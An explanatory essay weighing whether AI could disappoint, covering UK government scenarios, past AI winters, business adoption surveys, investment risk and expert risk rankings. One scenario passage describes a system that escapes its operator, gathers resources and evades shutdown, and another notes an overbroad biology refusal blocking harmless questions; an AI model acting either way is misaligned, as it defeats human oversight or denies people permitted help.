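AI would become irrelevant if it fell short of what people expected and made little difference to their lives. This would kill nobody directly, but it would be expensive, because companies have committed trillions of dollars to AI and governments hope it will end years of slow productivity growth.

### What irrelevance can mean

Someone who predicts that AI will disappoint may be making any of four claims, and each problem would need a different remedy.

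| Claim | What happens | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | AI systems stop improving much | New research ideas, more data or more computing power |
| Slow adoption | Good systems exist, but organisations lack the skills or software to use them | Training and better computer systems |
| Crash | AI companies earn less than investors expected, and their value collapses | Less borrowing and stronger banks |
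| Underuse | Fear or badly designed rules stop people from using AI where it would do good | Better evidence and better rules |

Any of these can happen without the others. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value, yet more people used the internet every year. Investors had been right that the internet would matter, but wrong about how soon it would be profitable and for which companies. AI progress could also stall without reducing the use of AI, because companies could spend years finding uses for the models they already have.

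Slow adoption and underuse look alike from outside because in both cases a working system isn't used. A hospital that can't connect an AI system to its old patient records has an adoption problem. It is underusing AI if it could connect the system and patients would benefit, but its managers don't use it because they fear bad publicity.

A fifth claim is that humans, rather than AI, will become irrelevant. In "Transformation Economy", one of the 2026 scenarios from the Government Office for Science, large companies run with very few staff, and the remaining people overrule AI less and less often. That can happen only if AI succeeds, so this is almost the opposite of the claim that AI will disappoint.

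### From "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn"

British officials first imagined a disappointing future for AI in 2023. The full version of this scenario, "AI Disappoints", appears in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The trouble starts in 2025, when companies delay several high-profile systems that still make too many mistakes. Investors pull out, and a brief financial crisis follows. Many start-ups fail, and the big technology firms take a larger share of the market.

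Investors then move their money into quantum computing and fusion energy, where researchers are starting to make progress. Many AI researchers despair because they think they could fix most of the remaining problems with enough funding. Slow progress drives away investment, which slows progress further. By 2030 AI has raised productivity only marginally, and most jobs have changed little.

The crash imagined for 2025 did not happen. When the Government Office for Science revised the scenarios in 2026, it noted that outside funding for AI companies had grown by over 200% in 2025. The office now considers AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint" and has replaced the old scenario with the milder "Slow Burn".

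In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data about specialised work are scarce, and current designs reach their limits. AI still writes nearly all code and beats experts at cybersecurity, but skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and other open-ended work. Organisations use AI widely but give it little freedom to act, and it spreads through the economy about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century.

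The office gave "Slow Burn" its lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, which still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The scenario also scored 1 for adoption, which the office regards as the lowest plausible level for 2030. "Open Frontier", a second scenario with the same technical slowdown, has much wider use of AI and much more crime.

| | AI Disappoints (written in 2023) | Slow Burn (2026) | Open Frontier (2026) |
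|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 | Makes factual errors and needs close supervision | Writes nearly all code but is weak at open-ended work | The same as in "Slow Burn" |
| Fall in the markets | 2025, with a brief financial crisis | 2028, with slower growth but no British recession | 2028, as cheaper open-weight models win customers |
| Use | Low, with most people indifferent | Wide but shallow, with considerable public opposition | Considerable, especially in technology and finance |
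| Misuse | Relatively low | Defenders mostly keep up | Attackers mostly stay ahead |

In "Open Frontier", the market falls for a different reason. Businesses find that cheap open-weight models are good enough for most purposes, so the leading companies lose value while their customers benefit. This would disappoint investors, but AI would be far from irrelevant.

### The AI winters

AI has disappointed people before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. Britain soon cut most of its funding for AI research, and the US Defense Department's research agency reduced its support too.

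Interest revived in the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. These programs cost a lot to maintain and failed on cases the rules did not cover. In 1987 the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many of them, and investors and governments lost interest again. Researchers call the two slumps AI winters.

Neither slowdown lasted. Throughout both, a few researchers kept working on neural networks, which later became the basis of today's models. The Government Office for Science warns that a future slowdown could end similarly, with a sudden breakthrough that surprises institutions because they have stopped paying attention.

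A third AI winter would probably hurt research more than everyday use. Few people outside large organisations used expert systems, but about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week by October 2025. Many would presumably keep using it even if it never improved.

### What a disappointment would cost

Missed benefits are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims. In *AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) treated underuse as a danger alongside overuse and misuse. They worried that fear, ignorance or overreaction might lead a society to use AI less than it should, and compared this to the public backlash against nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

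*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the United Nations' advisory body on AI, uses the phrase "missed uses" for benefits that people give up through excessive caution. One of its examples is education. AI in schools raises concerns about children's privacy, but keeping it out may also harm the hundreds of millions of students who lack good learning materials.

Both arguments depend on the technology working. If AI stalls, nobody has missed out on benefits it could never provide, but the money spent on it is still lost. British government researchers showed the "AI Disappoints" scenario to members of the public, who saw waste as its main risk.

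In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year, roughly the size of Britain's, missing out on even a 1% gain would cost £30 billion every year. That is more than 20 times what UK Finance's members lost to fraud in 2025. But the amounts don't reflect how much people are harmed, because a fraud victim who loses a pension suffers far more than someone whose pay rises a little less than it might have.

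A crash would also hurt people who never invested in AI. In "Slow Burn", lenders become more cautious and British companies of all kinds invest less. The Government Office for Science expects large technology companies to survive and the economy to avoid a recession, but many start-ups collapse and their staff presumably lose their jobs.

The two editions of the scenarios differ on whether AI safety research would also suffer. In "AI Disappoints", slow progress gives safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", companies short of money cut safety research.

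A slowdown in AI could increase or reduce the amount of safety work done before a dangerous new ability arrives, depending on whether the extra time makes up for the lost funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on safety and have two years before the ability arrives, which gives them 2,000 person-years of work. If a crash halves their number but delays the danger to five years, they have 2,500. If it leaves only 300 of them, they have 1,500. A collapse in share prices would probably cut safety budgets, whereas a shortage of computer chips might not.

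### Whether slower progress is safer

Many people would be relieved if AI disappointed. The Government Office for Science had researchers discuss the 2023 scenarios with 32 members of the public in three places, who preferred "AI Disappoints" to the other four. "The others were more gloomy," said one participant, who liked that society and jobs were still there. Some were comfortable with wasting money if it meant avoiding the dangers. This is weak evidence about public opinion, because the group was small and officials had deliberately made every scenario challenging. But the preference is reasonable, since an AI that can't design a virus or run a cyberattack can't help anyone else do so.

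"Open Frontier" is the best test of this view, because AI is no more capable there than in "Slow Burn", but the Government Office for Science scored security at only 2 out of 5, compared with 4 in "Slow Burn". In "Open Frontier", open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and people can easily remove their safeguards. States and criminal groups use them to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. Occasionally an operator loses control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down.

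A slowdown at the frontier may help dangerous abilities spread. If the best models barely improve, an open-weight model six months behind them is almost as good. Governments in "Open Frontier" also cooperate less, and Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese models.

The scenario shows that slow progress and widespread misuse are compatible, though it can't prove that they would occur together, since its writers chose the outcome. A stall would stop AI from acquiring new dangerous abilities but leave the existing ones in place. By the end of 2026, those included breaking into a well-secured simulated company network without help.

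The public's relief is still partly justified. The same officials gave security the lowest possible score, 1, in "Take-Off", where progress accelerates. Slower progress probably reduces the worst dangers, particularly loss of control over systems more capable than their operators. It does much less to reduce crime, because criminals need only the models they already have.

### Whether AI has stalled

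Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that researchers can compare models released years apart. According to figures Epoch published in late 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled it. This rise was faster than the earlier trend.

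In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reached a similar conclusion about the skills that matter for AI research. They added that these skills are getting harder to measure. A model that solves nearly every problem in a test can hardly score any higher, so a flat line on an old benchmark may mean that models have nearly mastered it.

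The most striking examples come from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science open since the 1970s.

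These results already fit "Slow Burn" poorly, because in that scenario AI is still limited at producing new insights in 2030. They also rule out "AI Disappoints" as a description of the present, since an AI that struggles with multi-step tasks could not have written such proofs.

Ordinary work is a better test of whether AI will matter to most people, and the results there are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

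Part of the reason may be that a computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. A research plan or a difficult letter to a client is much harder to mark. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

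AI progress had not stalled overall by December 2026, but it could still slow. The Government Office for Science reports that developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030, although they might make up for it with artificial data and other kinds of training. Much of the recent improvement may have come from rapid growth in computing power. If investment crashed and that growth stopped, progress could stall even without a technical limit.

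### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had recently used AI to produce goods or services when the bureau first asked in September 2023. The share had reached about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any part of the business, which immediately raised the figure, so the results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

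*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the bureau's newer data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows AI use rising by about seven percentage points in less than a year. At that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the autumn of 2029.

Surveys of other groups give very different totals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most of whom said their firms used AI.

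| Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| US businesses | Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| US businesses | November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| US businesses | Early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| British businesses | 2026 | Any use | About 25% |
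| Executives in four countries | Published February 2026 | Active use by the firm | 69% |

Size probably explains some of the gap, because most American businesses are very small and small ones use AI less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the bureau's October data that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI. Willison was updating a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo that appeared to show large companies losing interest. AI use rose steadily in businesses of every size during 2026, so it was too hasty to read that chart as the start of the disappointment.

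### Why it has changed so little at work

Widespread use of AI has had surprisingly little effect. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine executives in ten reported that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but the average was only an hour and a half a week, so a firm can use AI while its work stays almost the same.

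The Census Bureau's survey results on jobs look similar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not affected their total employment in the previous six months. Another 2.3% reported that AI had increased it, and 2.0% that AI had reduced it. The economist Tabarrok summed up the record as "so far, so good".

These figures understate AI's effect, because most of the businesses weren't using it. If only AI users reported a change, roughly one in four of them did. But the answers are imprecise. When the bureau asked the same question two years earlier, 5.4% of businesses reported a change, though only about 5% reported using AI. Some must have been guessing or thinking of uses that the bureau's narrower question about AI use left out.

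The Government Office for Science cites experiments in which AI raised workers' productivity on particular tasks by up to 56%. Such gains are smaller when averaged across a whole company. Suppose AI halves the time a task takes, the task fills a tenth of the working day, and a third of the staff use AI for it. The company then saves less than 2% of its staff's time, and it benefits only if they do something useful with that time.

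The executives forecast gains of about that size. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. A productivity gain of less than half a percentage point a year would be useful, but it is far from the transformation that AI companies predict.

Both surveys predate the strongest models of 2026, so the effects may have grown since. On the evidence so far, AI has made little difference to most companies' productivity. Slow adoption therefore describes late 2026 much better than a stall does.

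### The case that institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect this pattern to continue. They consider AI a transformative technology and think its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the models. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, developed the idea in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They also called electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they did not mean the word as an insult.

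Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Some AI executives predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Sceptics reply that the slow step is testing drugs on people, not finding promising ones. The tests take years for reasons of safety and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the obstacle but think the sceptics should also ask whether researchers could safely speed up the tests, for instance by doing some of them in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

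Private use of AI has spread faster than business use, which supports the case that AI will disappoint. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute, and hundreds of millions of people have. A company may first have to organise its data, train its staff, and decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake. In Britain only about a quarter of firms use AI, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do.

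New companies might get around slow institutions instead of waiting for them to change. In "Transformation Economy", start-ups built around AI take customers from established firms, which then accept legal risks they would once have avoided. This seems plausible in software or marketing, where a small firm can sell to anyone, but less so in medicine or electricity, where newcomers must meet the same safety rules as everyone else. The pace will probably vary widely between industries, so a national average may hide rapid change in some and almost none in others.

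Slow institutions also delay the benefits of AI more than the harms. A hospital needs a budget, a contract and a safety review before it can use a new system, while a fraudster needs none of these. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't rely on restricting access or making the models safe. They say the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

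### The money

Investors have bet on much faster change. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Some of that total is unrelated to AI, and some is for leases that run for up to 30 years. But Fortune reported the same month that the first four companies planned up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

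Much of this equipment will wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If $740 billion of buildings and machines lasted five years on average, the companies would have to earn almost $150 billion a year above their running costs to get the money back. Each further year of spending at that level would raise that figure by the same amount. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week may not be willing to pay enough to cover this.

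The suppliers are earning money. In November 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. About 93% came from data centres. But Nvidia's revenue is mostly other companies' spending on AI, so it shows how much they are investing, not whether they will earn that money back. Sales to end users are better evidence of that. The Government Office for Science found that revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing several-fold each year.

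Share prices show how uncertain investors are. Anthropic sold shares to the public for $83 each on November 19, 2026, and they rose 17% on the first day. Within a week they had fallen below $83, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, Fortune reported. Little about the company's long-term prospects can have changed in those two weeks.

The British officials argued in June that a fall in AI shares would be milder than the crash of 2008. They reasoned that real investment supports the high prices, and that the companies have often paid for it from past profits instead of borrowing. This argument has weakened. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. The two companies can cover the difference from savings for a while, but then they would have to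 borrow, sell shares or build less.

A crash is therefore still a serious possibility, and strong technical progress may even contribute to it. If better methods let open-weight developers offer similar models for much less, as in "Open Frontier", customers would gain but the companies that had paid for the data centres would lose. The office doubts that a downturn would stop AI from transforming the economy or prevent its worst dangers. Data centres that had already opened would remain, and their new owners might rent them out more cheaply.

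### Fear, rules and good uses

Underuse is the hardest of these problems to measure, because it depends on what would have happened if people had used AI more. There is some evidence that people avoid AI even when it helps. The Government Office for Science cites a study of psychological advice in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. In another study, people wanted self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before they would accept them.

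Such preferences aren't always mistakes. Someone who asks for advice may want sympathy from another person as well as a correct answer. People may also reasonably distrust a machine whose failures they can't predict. Not every refusal to use AI should count as a lost benefit.

Kapoor and colleagues give two examples of what they see as excessive caution: bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers. Their case on cars is strong. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If a city keeps such cars out and people drive themselves instead, more people will get hurt.

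Safety measures for AI models can have the same effect. Anthropic's broad block on biology questions in Fable 5 also kept students and doctors from getting harmless answers. Whether that loss was worth accepting depends on how much the model would have helped an attacker, which has been hard to measure in the laboratory trials.

A restriction can also be justified even when the AI is safer on average. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction. An average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars behave around a freeway closure, where a mistake at high speed could kill a road worker. Regulators would have to compare Waymo's record on freeways with that of human drivers on the same roads to decide whether the ban is underuse, but the ban stops the company from collecting more of that data in California.

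## How experts rank the scenarios

A stolen pension, an epidemic and a benefit that never arrives are hard to compare. Experts who rank the dangers of AI often disagree because they use different criteria, and they don't always state them.

Some experts rank the scenarios by how likely they are, and others by how bad they would be. Insurers multiply the two to get an expected loss, so a 1% chance of losing $100 counts as $1. The order can change again if we consider how much of the harm AI adds, whether the harm could be undone, or how much of it a reasonable effort would prevent.

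### One set of numbers, several rankings

All the figures in this example are invented. A planner looks five years ahead and measures all harm in dollars, counting each death as $8 million. The planner compares four scenarios: a deliberate epidemic that kills a million people, a wave of online fraud, a long blackout caused by hackers or a rogue AI, and AI adding much less to the economy than people expected. The last column shows how much expected loss the planner could prevent by spending $1 billion on each scenario.

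| Invented figures | Chance in five years | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Part added by AI | Loss prevented by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 1% | $8,000 billion | $80 billion | $48 billion | $8 billion |
| Fraud | 90% | $100 billion | $90 billion | $30 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Blackout | 4% | $500 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Disappointment | 20% | $600 billion | $120 billion | None | $6 billion |

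Fraud is the most likely scenario and the epidemic is the worst. Disappointment has the largest expected loss, but it ranks last when the planner counts only the harm that AI adds, because if AI brings no benefits, people lose only the money they spent on it. The blackout has the smallest expected loss, yet preparing for it is the best use of the $1 billion, because in this example spare equipment and restart drills are cheap and work well.

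Taking reversibility into account would give the epidemic more weight. A bank can refund a victim of fraud and a company can adopt AI a few years late, but deaths cannot be reversed. If the planner counted deaths double for that reason, the epidemic's expected loss would rise to $160 billion, the largest of the four.

The order also changes easily. If the chance of an epidemic were 2% instead of 1%, a difference too small for anyone to measure, the epidemic would have the largest expected loss even without the extra weight. The dollar value assigned to each death matters even more. At $100,000 per death, the rate implied by the thresholds in Saeri and colleagues' survey, the epidemic would come last, with an expected loss of only $1 billion.

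### The Delphi study

Few surveys had compared many AI risks before Saeri and colleagues published theirs in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel, show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and ask again. Panel members can correct misunderstandings and learn from each other's arguments without contradicting a famous colleague in public.

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

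MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording of the main question. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely each was to occur from a given risk between 2025 and 2030. They answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

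These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
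| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Ranking it against disasters such as a bioweapon or a blackout therefore compares a cause with its possible effects.

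The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because the risks are probably correlated and they never asked the experts about the combined probability. Treating the 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Where the four scenarios fit

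The survey didn't ask about any of the four scenarios by name. The weapons and cyberattacks category combines biological weapons with malicious software and autonomous weapons. Slattery attributed its high rank mostly to hacking, telling Burnham that infrastructure depends on software and that AI's coding skills are improving especially fast. The 21.0% may therefore reflect more concern about hacking than about engineered disease.

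Fraud and scams, the category closest to ordinary crime, did not rank among the top five risks for severity. Even with pragmatic mitigations, experts estimated the chance of catastrophe at above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Fraud was not one of those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%.

Human attacks on the grid count as cyberattacks. The closest category to a seizure by an AI system is AI pursuing its own goals. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from that category at about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigations. Overreliance, the category closest to gradual delegation, ranked only twentieth for severity.

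Irrelevance was not among the 24 risks the experts were asked about, so its absence from the top of the list doesn't show that they thought it unlikely or unimportant. The closest risk was "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI that fails when people depend on it, for example in a hospital. An AI so disappointing that nobody used it would cause very little of this harm.

### What mitigations changed

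Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, and by nine for weapons and cyberattacks. Besides those two misuse-related dangers, the risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralisation (11%).

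The larger reductions might mean that some risks are easier to reduce, but risks that start higher also have further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their study can't separate these explanations. The large drop for competitive dynamics is somewhat surprising, since companies in a race have strong reasons to avoid precautions that slow them down. Experts may have imagined quite different policies, because the researchers deliberately described the mitigations only briefly.

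The panel agreed more about who should act. For most risks, it held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible, and considered users and the wider public the most exposed to harm. This matters when ranking the scenarios by what can be done about them, because the people with the most to lose from fraud or a blackout can do little to prevent either.

### How far to trust the percentages

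The figures in the table are averages of the experts' opinions, which can hide deep disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three-quarters of a panel see a 5% chance of catastrophe and the rest see a 70% chance. The average is about 21%, an estimate that nobody on the panel gave. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The 95% intervals allow for chance differences in who was on the panel, but they don't show whether the experts are right.

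In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the severity score is an average of the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. But catastrophic harm starts at a million deaths, so the second risk is far worse in expected deaths. This is also how false information could score almost as high as dangerous capabilities on severity despite having a much lower chance of catastrophe.

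Catastrophes on the scale also vary in severity. One example of a catastrophic infrastructure failure is "multiple countries without power", with no minimum duration. Read literally, this might include the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted less than a day. The researchers told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A short blackout could therefore put a risk in the same category as a million deaths would.

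The experts' comments show how easily financial losses reach the top level. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed $20 billion a year, which would add up to the $100 billion threshold in five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. An expert who thought this way could say a risk had a high chance of causing catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

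The way researchers recruited their panel may also have raised the estimates. They invited 826 people, directly or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them took part. They also recruited through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. People who worry a lot about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers, and each expert rated only their own specialties, where they may worry most. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America.

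Some evidence suggests that specialists and the wider panel see the risks differently. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, ahead of power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance came eighth, far above its place in the severity ranking. The researchers suggest that experts may find risks outside their field more striking, or care about harms that the scale doesn't capture well.

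MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. This is a fair reason to take the results seriously. However, the full paper cites dam-safety guidelines for the claim, and engineers can estimate a dam's risk by inspecting it and studying the records of dams that failed. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a convenient line for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

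### How much of the risk comes from AI

Slattery (2026) announced the study in the online forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of danger instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that if they barely changed, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them as its use became widespread.

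This objection applies most strongly to crime and cyberattacks, which were already causing enormous losses before chatbots existed. The survey had no separate question about a world without AI, so its results can't show whether the objection is right.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If governments also required screening of DNA orders and AI companies had stronger safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

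These figures separate the risk that AI adds, 1.2 percentage points a year, from the risk that already existed. They also include an estimated benefit for particular measures, whereas the Delphi panel had to imagine what "pragmatic" meant. Over five years, a 1.5% yearly risk adds up to about 7%, and a 0.4% risk to about 2%. We can't directly compare these totals with the Delphi study's 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, because that figure covers many more kinds of attack and counts large financial losses.

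Experts can get even narrow questions wrong. Most of those in the 2025 survey did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so on the test by the time the results came out. Forecasters, by contrast, overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial. Both questions were about what AI could do or help people do within a few years, which is easier to predict than the chance of an unprecedented epidemic.

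Forecasts about broader disasters vary even more. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These figures are far below the Delphi results, but much of the gap comes from the tournaments' definition of catastrophe, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

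They are somewhat reassured that estimates on forecasting platforms are broadly consistent with their own "within an order of magnitude". By this standard, an estimate of 20% would agree with one of 2%, and a tenfold difference is large enough to reorder most of the list.

### Writing the disaster before pricing it

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can list all the things that might go wrong with frontier AI, which is a problem even before anyone estimates probabilities. Doctors who test a new drug, by contrast, know that it might damage the liver, and they know what liver damage looks like and costs. Analysts also tend to assume that the worst future event will resemble the worst one in the past, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

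They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly. They base this on an American terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary attack at a specific place and time. In one exercise, the attack was a radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

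The simplest version of the mathematics treats disasters as random events that occur at a steady average rate. If *N* events happen in a given period and each causes a loss *Z*, the total loss is:

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where *n* = *N*

The expected total loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event, provided the size of the losses doesn't depend on how many events occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious grid attack happens once in 50 years on average and costs $200 billion. The expected loss over five years is 0.1 × $200 billion, or $20 billion. A million frauds of $20,000 each over the same period would also cost $20 billion. But there is about a 90% chance of no grid attack in those five years, whereas the fraud losses would arrive steadily. A government that ranked only by expected loss would treat the two as equal, even though it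 needs large reserves for a grid attack and a regular budget for fraud.

This approach could fix a weakness of the Delphi study, in which two experts who rated "weapons and cyberattacks" might have imagined different disasters. It could also add likelihoods to the British government's scenarios, which have none. For example, a written account of "Slow Burn" would let economists estimate the cost of disappointment as well as the cost of an epidemic.

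Underwriters have no record of past claims for most AI disasters, so their figures would still rest on judgement. Stories can also mislead, because added detail often makes an account seem more likely when it actually makes it less so. This is one reason to keep the writers and the underwriters apart. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty, but expect it to reduce both complacency and exaggerated fear.

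### Worst cases, present harm and guesses

People who rank the scenarios by their worst case argue that even a small chance of extinction might deserve more attention than a large and certain loss of money. Banks have had decades to improve their defences against fraud, they reason, but nobody would get a second attempt after an extinction. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger," Axios reported.

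This argument is convincing for irreversible harms, but we can't use it to rank the scenarios without some idea of how likely they are. Almost any scenario has a terrible version. A blackout might start a nuclear war, and AI that falls short of expectations might delay the cure for a future plague. A planner who considers only the worst version of each scenario will end up ranking them by how extreme an outcome their writers were willing to imagine.

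Other experts put present harm first. One member of the Delphi panel gave priority to biased decisions, misinformation and AI-assisted attacks because they were "unfolding right now" and didn't depend on speculative breakthroughs. Present harms have identifiable victims, and people can test whether a remedy works. By this standard, crime ranks above the other three scenarios. But a first biological attack would look unimportant until it happened, when many of the best precautions would come too late.

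A more basic objection is that the probabilities mean very little. Estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, vary widely. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some estimates refer to human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. LeCun regards any figure as a wild guess. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says much the same but has still offered an estimate of 10% to 20%.

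Hinton's position is less contradictory than it sounds. A government that spends ten times as much on preventing fraud as on preventing epidemics has judged their relative importance, even if nobody wrote down a probability. Writing one down, even as a guess, at least lets other people argue with it.

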